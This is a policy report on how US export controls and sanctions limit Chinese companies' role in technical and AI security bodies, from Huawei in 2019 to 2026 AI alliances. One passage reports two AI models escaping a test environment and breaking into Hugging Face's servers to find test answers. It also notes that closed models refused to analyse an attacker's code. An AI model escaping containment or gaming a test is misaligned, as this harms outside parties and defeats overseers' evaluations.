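Export controls can also remove a company from a technical body even if no official asked for its removal or knew the body existed. Once the Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List, American members of the same body may break the law by sending the company certain information. Their lawyers then have to decide what the company may still attend, read and receive.

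### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, keeps the Entity List. The list covers foreign organisations that officials reasonably believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides whom to add. A listed company can apply in writing for removal.

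BIS's *§ 744.16 Entity List* requires exporters to get a licence before sending a listed company the items specified in that company's entry. The usual licence exceptions are almost never available. Huawei's entry, from 2019, covers everything that falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. The section restricts only what is sent to a listed company. It does not forbid anyone to meet the company, sit on a committee with it, or accept money or anything else from it.

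Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases controlled technology or source code when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or through a spoken or written exchange, in the United States or abroad. A conversation at a conference in Geneva or handing over a password that opens a folder of code can therefore require a licence. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so the controls do not cover a budget or a list of candidates for a board.

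### Published information and standards

These rules don't cover most open scientific work. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is presenting it at a conference generally open to interested people. The exemption also covers work on its way to publication, such as a manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference.

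Published material is generally exempt from export controls because a licence requirement would protect little if a listed company could download the material anyway. An American lab that posts a model's weights for anyone to copy and pass on therefore needs no licence, even if a listed Chinese rival downloads them. However, some published encryption software remains controlled unless it meets further conditions, as do certain files for making firearms.

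A second exemption covers work on technical standards, even before anything is public. Since July 2024, companies have been able to share technology and software for a "standards-related activity" outside the export rules if they meet two conditions, which BIS (2024) set out in a new version of § 734.10:

- The material must be of low sensitivity. It qualifies if it does not appear on the Commerce Control List, if the list controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or if it belongs to certain categories of cryptography.
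- The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it.

BIS defines a standard broadly, as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Companies drafting a public method for testing AI models could probably rely on this exemption, but those exchanging secret attacks on each other's models could do so only if the exchange served such a standard.

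### How Treasury sanctions differ

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which is separate from the Entity List. Blocking sanctions freeze the property of listed parties and bar Americans from almost all dealings with them. A company can be on either list or both. IEEE (2019), the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, warned its members that its advice on the Entity List might not apply to anyone also under Treasury sanctions.

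Services matter most for a membership body. In its *Institutional Eligibility*, the AI conference NeurIPS treats peer review, editing and publishing as services it may not provide to an SDN. It refuses submissions from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. A company on the Entity List faces no such obstacle to publishing a paper. So if Bessent meant blocking sanctions when he threatened sanctions over distillation, they would shut a Chinese developer out of far more than being on the Entity List would.

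### A listed lab applies to join an alliance

Suppose an American alliance of AI companies holds public seminars, charges dues, keeps its testing tools in a private code repository and circulates reports of unpublished vulnerabilities. A Chinese lab applies to join. The lab is on the Entity List, with an entry as broad as Huawei's, but not on the Treasury's list. The alliance's lawyer has to decide what the lab may do.

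The lab may attend the seminars if they are open. IEEE considers a meeting open if the organisers intend all interested and technically qualified people to be able to attend, attendees may take notes, and any fee is reasonably related to the meeting's cost. In reply to a standards organisation, BIS said that information can count as published even if people must join and pay to get it, as long as any interested member of the public could do so. An alliance that votes on each applicant would struggle to meet that test.

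A lab on the Entity List may also pay dues. IEEE concluded that the list does not regulate transfers of money, and that IEEE could accept sponsorship from listed companies and reimburse their employees' travel. The lab's representatives could vote in elections and discuss the budget, because those meetings need not involve technology.

The lab cannot access the private repository without a licence, because reading source code counts as a release and code that only members can see is not published. BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) gave almost exactly this example, listing access to a "non-public or closed document repository" among the exchanges that need authorisation. The US Department of Commerce withdrew that opinion in June 2020, so the lawyer cannot cite it as current guidance, but the licence requirement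 and the definition of a release remain. The alliance could publish the code, apply for a licence, or give the lab a separate folder limited to material that qualifies under the standards exemption.

Unpublished vulnerability reports are the hardest to judge. A warning that a product has a flaw and needs updating may contain no controlled technology. A report with source code, or with details of how a member built its system, probably does. If the finder plans to publish the report after a fix, a lawyer might invoke the exemption for work on its way to publication, but that exemption concerns editors, reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research and conference organisers, not members of a private alliance. A cautious lawyer would advise against sharing the detailed reports, or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

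It would be easier for the lab to tell the alliance about flaws it had found in American models, because the alliance would be receiving information. Problems would start when an American engineer replied with technical questions that revealed how the model worked.

Based on these answers, the lab could pay dues and vote but still miss most of what makes a security alliance worth joining. Membership lists therefore don't reliably show what the law prevents. If the lab were a Specially Designated National (SDN), the lawyer would normally have to refuse even its dues.

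### Huawei in 2019

On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Several technical bodies then faced these questions and answered them differently.

Within six days, on 22 May, IEEE told its volunteers that people from listed companies could remain members and attend open conferences, but could not see other people's manuscripts until IEEE had accepted them for publication. In practice, this ended their work as ordinary peer reviewers. The guidance also barred them from private technical discussions and from ordering an IEEE coffee mug shipped from the United States.

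The China Computer Federation responded that it would suspend its dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE meanwhile asked the US government how far the controls applied. On 2 June its president, José Moura, announced that Huawei employees could edit and review papers again. Moura (2019) explained in *A message from the IEEE President* that IEEE had moved quickly to protect volunteers from legal risk and significant penalties. IEEE's revised statement also let listed companies' employees order the mug for delivery to their homes, but it still barred them from joining closed technical discussions.

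The regulations had exempted manuscripts sent to reviewers since 2016, so IEEE's first guidance was stricter than the rules required. IEEE relied on the exemption only after talking with officials.

Huawei lost more in September 2019, when the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended it. At the time, 492 cybersecurity teams in 92 countries shared information about threats through FIRST. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* quotes a statement in which the forum regretted having to suspend the company to comply with changing export rules. Huawei lost access to the special interest groups that exchange details of threats, and to an automated platform for sharing information on malware. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, said that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part.

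FIRST did not exclude Chinese companies in general. TechNode's (2019) report on the suspension named Alibaba among the forum's notable members. The suspended company was excluded because of its listing, and probably also because of the advisory opinion BIS had posted on 19 August, which used closed groups and private repositories as examples. FierceTelecom attributed the suspension to legal advice about rule changes in the previous month. FIRST's statement did not name the opinion, so the evidence for a connection is the timing and how closely the opinion's examples matched the forum's work.

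The suspension was supposed to be temporary, and FIRST said it would work with Huawei and BIS to resolve the concerns. But a directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of incident-response teams, lists Huawei's team as outside FIRST since 2 September 2019. The entry was last changed in November 2025. TF-CSIRT also considered the team for its own accreditation twice, but did not accept it in 2020 or 2024. The entry gives no reasons, and Huawei may never have asked FIRST to take it back.

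Other bodies restricted only part of Huawei's participation. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019) kept the company as a member but temporarily restricted its participation in activities covered by the order. The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, suspended Huawei's access to members-only information, according to CEO Update's *Tech group lifts ban on Chinese company Huawei*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic technical standards, changed nothing. IETF LLC, the American company that administers it, was as subject to US law as IEEE and had also consulted lawyers. Its *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) explained that the export rules were "largely inapplicable" because the IETF works in public and publishes its output freely online.

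### Commerce relaxes the rules for standards

BIS spent the next five years trying to undo the effect on standards work. BIS (2022) and BIS's 2024 rule recount the sequence.

| Date | What BIS did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Issued a temporary licence | US companies could work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised bodies |
| August 2019 | Dropped that provision as unnecessary and posted the advisory opinion | Companies had to work out which exchanges were public enough |
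| June 2020 | Withdrew the opinion and wrote a standards exemption | Companies could release some low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations |
| September 2022 | Extended the exemption | It covered many other listed companies, and more software and cryptography |
| July 2024 | Took qualifying standards work out of the export rules | It covered all the restricted users in that part of the regulations |

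The 2020 version of the exemption named only Huawei and its affiliates, so companies could not count on it when working with others on the Entity List. In August 2021 the Finnish company Nokia paused its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for mobile networks that combine equipment from different suppliers. Some of the alliance's Chinese members were on the Entity List, and Nokia feared American penalties. The listed companies stayed in the alliance, and Nokia resumed work in September after the alliance changed its participation documents and procedures.

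BIS loosened the rules to protect American leadership in standards. It argued in 2024 that giving up that leadership was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies see some low-level technology. Standards bodies had begun to regard the United States as a less than ideal place to meet, and foreign competitors could write standards without American companies taking part.

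Security bodies benefited less than standards bodies. One organisation had told BIS that it lost valuable and sometimes urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities when the exemption did not cover its information-sharing. Another commenter warned that listed companies, many of them large, might not report the flaws they found if standards bodies shut them out. BIS agreed that limits on sharing harm security, but its exemption still applies only to standards. A group that exchanges threat reports for purposes other than developing standards is in much the same legal position as FIRST was in 2019.

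### NeurIPS and the wrong list

The same problem arose in AI research in March 2026, in a dispute over the rules of NeurIPS, a research conference. Many of the companies that AI security bodies might admit publish there. In a handbook of 23 March, the foundation that runs NeurIPS said it could not provide services such as peer review to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions.

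The policy as first published went well beyond the Treasury's blocking list. It would have barred researchers at any entity under US sanctions, according to Baptista of Reuters. The Wire China (2026) found dozens of Chinese entities in the database the policy relied on, including major telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

Chinese organisations retaliated within days. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The association and the China Computer Federation called for a boycott and withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend. Some researchers with no connection to the listed institutions also objected. The Transmitter quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the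 National University of Singapore, who refused to referee papers and called the policy absurd.

The organisers withdrew it on 27 March. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its legal team, apologised, and denied any intention to go beyond its legal obligations. It changed a link, clarified the text and limited the ban to SDNs. The corrected text still places OFAC in the State Department, but OFAC is part of the Treasury. The Wire China reported in April that the fallout had persisted and that some Chinese scientists were declining invitations to help oversee the review of papers.

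Even the narrower policy may not settle what the law requires. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed its own ruling on editing scientific papers from embargoed countries such as Iran. Editing those papers is different from serving a named SDN, but the reversal shows that the Treasury's reading of "services" can change.

### Uncertainty and over-compliance

Lawyers and trade groups often argue that vague rules make companies avoid more than the law forbids. BIS wrote in 2024 that its export controls had created "an environment of uncertainty" in which US companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed companies took part. One commenter expected its legal department to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed company might be present. The rules require a licence to share certain information, not to attend a meeting, so such a ban would go further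 than the law requires. The commenters wanted looser rules and so had reason to stress the harm, but BIS largely agreed with them, even though it had reason to defend rules it had written.

Uncertainty only partly explains the pattern, because each of these bodies was reacting to a real prohibition and some of what they did was legally necessary. IEEE warned its volunteers that violations could lead to large fines or prison. FIRST's members were exchanging unpublished technical information. Calling its decision over-compliance would require evidence that Huawei could lawfully have received that material, and nobody has produced any.

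The IETF is the best evidence that the US listing of Huawei did not by itself require international bodies to exclude the company. It faced the listing in the same month as IEEE, with as little precedent, and its lawyers saw no reason to exclude anyone. The main difference was that nearly all the IETF's work was already public. IEEE, whose work is also mostly public, restricted Huawei more than it needed to and reversed course within 11 days. The bodies with the most private material kept Huawei at a greater distance, and FIRST has apparently done so for more than six years.

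Uncertainty therefore seems to widen an existing restriction, and clarification can narrow it again, but someone has to ask for it. At both IEEE and NeurIPS, Chinese researchers were already members, authors and reviewers, and their national associations could threaten to withdraw them. An alliance that starts without Chinese companies faces no such threat, so it could read the law too cautiously for years without anyone challenging it. This is an inference from two reversals, but it would help explain why over-compliance is easier to find in old, open institutions than in new, closed ones.

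### Zhipu's listing and the ones Commerce held back

Commerce listed Zhipu (now Z.ai) and its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying they were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Its stated reason did not involve distillation, which became Washington's main complaint more than a year later.

The listing affects private technical exchanges with Zhipu much more than public cooperation. Zhipu's 2024 safety pledge involved no transfer of American technology, so a listing would not have prevented it. American developers can still download Zhipu's open-weight models, because the restriction applies to what they send to the company. If they find a way to fix a flaw and publish it, Zhipu can use the fix too, but they would have to be much more careful about discussing the flaw privately with Zhipu's engineers. The listing could help explain Z.ai's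 absence from a 2026 company alliance, but only to the extent that the alliance's work is closed.

DeepSeek came close to the same position. An interagency committee approved it for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce never published the additions. Telecomlive's *U.S. held back blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms despite security concerns* relays the June 2026 Reuters report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. They said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

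*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a fuller account of the Reuters story, adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. By June 2026, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not address the report directly but said it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List.

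This differs from the explanation Axios's sources gave for the failure of a 2025 proposal to list Chinese AI labs, which was that officials feared stifling innovation. Both motives may have contributed. Either way, the administration had a legal tool ready that would have made it much harder to include DeepSeek in closed technical work, and chose not to use it. If the administration had been determined to keep Chinese labs out of every AI security body, it would have had little reason to hold back.

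After the reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated that Beijing opposes the use of the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The newspaper's headline quoted experts who called the reported decision a positive signal.

An unpublished approval has no legal effect on DeepSeek's partners. It may still affect their decisions, because anyone planning a long-term project with DeepSeek now knows that Commerce could complete the listing at short notice. Reuters' sources did not describe any alliance or company that had acted on that possibility.

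An export-control listing does not automatically cover every company in a group. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that as Huawei "quietly dropped off" the Internet Society's membership list in 2020, its American research arm, Futurewei, joined. Futurewei had a seat on the society's board by 2022. The committee saw this as part of a pattern of Chinese influence. In 2019, IEEE let employees of unlisted subsidiaries take part freely as individuals, but applied the parent's restrictions when they represented the subsidiary in work where the members are companies.

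BIS tried to close the gap in September 2025 with a rule extending the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. If it ends then, an alliance's lawyer will have to check who owns each applicant as well as whether the applicant itself is listed.

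The legal position is simpler for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which remain unlisted. Ordinary licence requirements for sending sensitive technology to China still apply to them, but an alliance could not cite a listing as its reason for rejecting one of them.

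## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its missing Chinese labs

None of those three developers appears on the published member lists of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the American chipmaker Nvidia launched with its partners on 27 July 2026. Z.ai is missing too, although Nvidia justified the alliance by citing an incident in which a Z.ai model helped contain a cyberattack. Companies founded the alliance while officials in Washington were debating restrictions on Chinese models, so it is a good case for examining whether companies leave Chinese labs out because they fear the government's reaction.

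### What the alliance does

Alliance members build and share open tools for protecting AI systems and for finding and fixing software flaws. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need AI models they can study, adapt and run on their own machines. Nvidia accepts that attackers can misuse open models, but it thinks closed models carry similar risks and that defenders should have both.

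Much of the alliance's work concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Members contribute code for an agent's harness, which is the software that feeds it information and lets it act, and for its permissions, logs and safeguards. Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, offered a file format that stops model weights from carrying hidden programs. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes tools added by Microsoft, Amazon, Visa and others, including one for automated attack tests and a language for setting what an agent may do. Most of these tools are open source, so a Chinese lab can use them without joining the alliance.

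The alliance also has a political purpose. Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers.

Nvidia ran the alliance for about five weeks. On 2 September it handed control to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects for companies that otherwise compete, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The foundation had been a partner from the start, and the alliance builds on two of its earlier efforts:

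- The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops security tools and good practice for open-source software.
- Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026, coordinates companies that repair flaws in critical open-source software and then disclose them. It handles reports on "confidentiality-first principles".

*The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) opens OpenSSF's technical work to anyone, including non-members. Nvidia's announcement of the new Open Secure AI Alliance contains no such rule and no admission criteria. Nvidia invited "governments, industry and researchers" to join and asked interested organisations to get in touch, but did not explain who would decide whether to admit them or on what grounds. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* offers its tools to "defenders everywhere".

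The alliance's most ambitious project is a proposed incident exchange called SAFE, short for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Companies would report AI security incidents to it confidentially and receive warnings and advice in return. Its proposed members include model developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and governments, and the categories listed by Virtualization & Cloud Review do not mention nationality. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends independent governance and invites public comments on the draft. An engineer at Z.ai could therefore comment on the draft, although Z.ai might later be unable to join the exchange.

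### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their cyber abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to work out what the intruders had done, but the models refused to analyze the attacker's code because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own servers. The model reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the intrusion, as The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* recounts.

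The incident supports Nvidia's argument that defenders need at least one capable model that no outside company can switch off or restrict. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) goes further and says Hugging Face could analyse the attack and repair the damage only because it had access to open models. Hugging Face may have needed an open model, but none of these accounts shows that it had to be Chinese.

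Hugging Face also ran GLM 5.2 without help from Z.ai, so the incident gives American companies a stronger reason to want Z.ai's models to stay legal than to want Z.ai in their alliance. Membership would matter more if they wanted Z.ai to fix flaws in GLM or tell them how attackers were misusing it.

### The open-weights letter

The political campaign began on Friday 24 July, three days before the alliance, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter supporting open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

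"Open Weights and American AI Leadership" argued that open weights carry real risks but that a stronger open ecosystem is a better response than prohibition, according to the Linux Foundation, another signatory of the letter. The software company Red Hat attributed the letter to Microsoft and said it signed because of the role of open models in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the letter but were not among the alliance's founders.

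### Who joined, and when

Launch reports gave different numbers of founders. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, counted 27, while Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, reported more than 40. The best figure is 37, from the full list of names the Linux Foundation published on launch day. The alliance was international from the start, with founders including NAVER and SK Telecom from South Korea and SAP and Siemens from Germany, but none of the 37 is Chinese.

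Two days later, StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* named companies that were not on the first list, such as Mistral, Nokia and Uber. By 4 August the alliance had grown to more than 120 members.

| Date in 2026 | Record | Size | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Linux Foundation's launch list | 37 | None |
| 29 July | StorageReview's partial list | More than 35 founding partners | None named |
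| 4 August | Nvidia's update on new members | More than 120 | No full list given |
| 25 October | Stored copy of Nvidia's launch announcement | 122 names | Lenovo |

The alliance added more than 80 organisations in eight days, which suggests that admission was easy for most applicants. That pace left little time to check each one in detail, though a company as prominent as Z.ai would probably have received more attention than a small software firm.

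Nvidia calls all 122 organisations "inaugural partners", including later members such as Amazon, which joined on 4 August. The October list therefore doesn't show which organisations joined at the start. It may also be slightly out of date, since the Linux Foundation had taken over the alliance by then.

### Lenovo's membership

Lenovo, the computer maker founded in Beijing, joined between 27 July and 25 October. It probably joined by 4 August, because the alliance already had more than 120 members by then and the total hardly changed afterwards. But Lenovo could have joined later if departures kept the total steady. SiliconANGLE named the investment company BlackRock as a member in August, and it is missing from Nvidia's October list.

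Lenovo's presence disproves the claim that the alliance accepts no Chinese companies. The Next Web was right that the alliance had no Chinese members at launch, but that had changed by October at the latest. Whether Lenovo counts as Chinese is debatable, since it operates worldwide and its shares trade in Hong Kong, but a rule against any company with Chinese roots would probably have excluded it.

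Lenovo is still a poor substitute for Z.ai because it mainly sells computers and servers, and the US government has not treated it like the model developers. Lenovo says it takes part in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the US cybersecurity agency CISA works with companies on cyber threats. CISA also helped issue the September advisory on distillation, and none of the six Chinese developers named in it is among the alliance's 122 members.

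Lenovo's membership shows that the alliance does not ban all Chinese companies, but members worried about Washington's reaction could still avoid developers that officials have accused, such as Z.ai.

### Why the large American labs stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at launch and are still missing from Nvidia's October list. Meta, which signed the open-weights letter, is missing too. A company can evidently stay out of the alliance for reasons unrelated to China.

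Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided not to join because of concerns about the weaponisation of open-weight models, and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, according to the technology news site The Stack. The Stack also reported that Nvidia had failed to persuade the two top labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, to join. At least some of the absent companies therefore chose not to join.

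OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do cooperate on security elsewhere, having helped to found Akrites a month earlier with Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic objected to the new alliance's position on open models. That objection would not explain Z.ai's absence, because Z.ai releases its own models openly and would benefit if the alliance's lobbying succeeded.

### Whether anyone invited Z.ai

The Next Web reported that Z.ai "has not been invited" but gave no source and quoted nobody from Z.ai or Nvidia on the subject. The claim is plausible, because Nvidia must have contacted most of the 37 founders before launch day to have their names ready, and it tried to recruit OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia was about to cite Z.ai's model as its main example, so if it made no similar effort with Z.ai, that was a choice.

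The lack of an invitation matters less after launch, because Nvidia then opened the alliance to expressions of interest from anyone in industry. Dozens of companies joined in the following week. Z.ai could have applied, and a refusal would have been much stronger evidence of exclusion than the lack of an invitation. Neither Nvidia nor the Linux Foundation mentioned an application from Z.ai in their announcements, though organisations would not normally publicise a rejected application.

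Z.ai might also have decided not to apply. Nvidia presented the alliance as a response to a choice facing "the United States and its partners", an awkward framing for a company on a US export blacklist. Joining would have given Z.ai little that it could not already download, and applying might have led to a public refusal. The launch coverage contains no statement from the company to support these possible motives.

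### Whether the Entity List kept it out

Of the four main Chinese developers, only Z.ai is on the Entity List. The listing gives American members' lawyers good reason for caution, but it does not make Z.ai's membership illegal.

Most of the alliance's tools are public, so the listing would matter mainly in private discussions about how to fix unpublished flaws. SAFE would raise the same problem if it began sending its members confidential technical reports, but the exchange did not exist in July and was only a draft a week later.

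The Entity List is therefore a reasonable explanation for limiting Z.ai's role, but a weaker one for leaving it out entirely. It does not explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are missing. Those three may have their own reasons, but an explanation that covers all four developers would be more convincing.

### Whether members feared Washington's reaction

Fear of the US government could explain all four absences. The alliance launched soon after the White House's accusation against Moonshot and the Treasury secretary's threat of sanctions. Sanctions could have forced American members to cut ties with a Chinese lab they had just admitted. Nvidia also needs export licences for some of its most valuable chips, so it has more to lose than most companies from a dispute with the Commerce Department.

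Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC, in comments that The Next Web quoted, that the debate in Washington was about whether to tolerate Chinese theft of intellectual property. He thought restrictions were likely and said any action would target Chinese companies rather than open-source AI. An alliance that accepted this view could protect itself by defending open models while keeping its distance from the Chinese companies that make many of them.

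But its members did disagree with the administration in public, opposing broad restrictions on open models. The Linux Foundation also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, which it called a legitimate technique, with misappropriation. At the time, distillation was officials' main charge against Chinese labs. DoorDash, one of the 37 founders, is still on the October list despite the House investigation into its use of Chinese AI.

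However, publicly opposing a policy is less risky than admitting a company that the government might sanction, so a company willing to do the first might still be afraid to do the second. Proof that the alliance excluded Chinese labs out of fear of the government's reaction would have to come from a member, for instance in a message advising against Z.ai because of how officials would react. The alliance's announcements contain no such evidence, and no public record shows an official asking Nvidia or the Linux Foundation to refuse a Chinese lab. The timing and the incentives make this explanation plausible but do not establish it.

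### Whether the alliance wanted to look American

The published statements better support a related explanation, that the alliance's leaders wanted policymakers to associate open models with the United States. The letter's title included "American AI Leadership". Nvidia named GLM 5.2 in its announcement but did not mention Z.ai or China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X only that "an open-weight frontier model" had helped. The Linux Foundation did not name the model in its account of the incident.

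The absence of Chinese labs is a consistent pattern with a clear political advantage. Opponents of open models could argue that restrictions would mainly hurt China. That argument would be harder to make against an alliance of American companies and allies such as SAP and NAVER than against one with Z.ai as a prominent member.

But Nvidia could leave Z.ai out of a press release without wanting to keep it out of the organisation. It may have omitted the name to keep attention on its argument about closed models, and would perhaps have accepted an application from Z.ai. Nvidia also added Lenovo to the list despite the wish to look American, though Lenovo attracts less attention in the debate over models.

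If Nvidia left Z.ai out to improve its chances with policymakers, this would still count as anticipatory exclusion, because the decision would depend on how the government might react. But the companies would be protecting a lobbying campaign rather than trying to avoid punishment, and might become more welcoming to Chinese labs once the debate over restrictions ended.

The Linux Foundation also named no Chinese company among the founders of Akrites, which included both closed and open developers. Akrites' announced purpose was to repair software, and it had no campaign for open models to protect, so concern about the image of open models cannot fully explain why Chinese companies are absent from these groups. Confidentiality probably matters more at Akrites, where members handle flaws before the public knows about them.

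An application from Alibaba or Moonshot would help show which of these explanations is right. If the alliance refused either company, it could not cite a listing or a general rule against Chinese companies as the reason, and the Linux Foundation would have to explain how the refusal fits its promise of neutral governance.

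## Sharing threat information and early access to models

Akrites keeps its flaw reports confidential because attackers could exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them. A group that shares such information would have reason to choose its members carefully even if the US government had no view on China. Its members may also want to keep out competitors that undercut them. Caution, rivalry and political pressure could each explain why a group has no Chinese companies, so it helps to look at what the members share and when they decided who could have it.

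### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page asked three things of an applicant:

- **Capability.** It must show that it can develop or deploy frontier AI models at scale.
- **A safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.
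- **Commitment.** It must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

The criteria do not mention nationality, and an applicant need not lead the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company less than a year behind the leaders can therefore qualify, and the strongest Chinese developers probably do. US security agencies complained in their September advisory that Chinese models kept narrowing the gap, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

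The safety record is harder to judge from outside. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but a signature doesn't show that it would hold back a model after a bad test result. A Chinese developer could probably meet the written criteria if it were willing to document its internal reviews, though the demand for a "proven commitment to AI safety" gives the Forum wide discretion to refuse. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have applied.

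The Forum had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director listed them in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). All six are American, so the Forum lacks European developers as well as Chinese ones.

### Sharing information about distillation

The members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. The article relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

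Detection is difficult because honest users make the same kinds of requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) describes several methods. Someone can ask a model to write out its reasoning on hard science problems and collect the answers as training data. They can also give it a draft chain of reasoning to correct, or ask it to mark another model's work and explain the marks. Each company sees only the requests sent to its own models, so a list of suspicious accounts or patterns from another company could help it recognise a campaign.

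That list would be just as useful to the people running the campaign. If DeepSeek or Moonshot did what the American labs allege, they could join these exchanges and learn which accounts the labs had noticed and which methods still worked.

That is a reason to exclude an accused company from the distillation work, but not from everything the members exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page also mentions capabilities that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Chinese developers presumably face users who want the same help, and a warning from one of those developers could be valuable. Meserole described the information-sharing arrangement as a voluntary "side agreement" that all members had joined. In principle, the Forum could admit a company without including it in the agreement, or share warnings about weapons with a company but withhold the distillation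 data.

### Anthropic's choice of partners for Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, aims to let defenders repair important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides the company, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. None of the 11 is Chinese, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

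Anthropic chooses the partners. In June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, and said each would have to meet its security requirements first. It selected organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). A large Chinese cloud or telecoms company would easily be important enough by that standard. The announcement does not name the countries.

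A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the company's Mythos model at a closed meeting in Singapore, an unofficial dialogue organised by the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic refused. The White House National Security Council was alarmed when it heard about the request, and US officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report.

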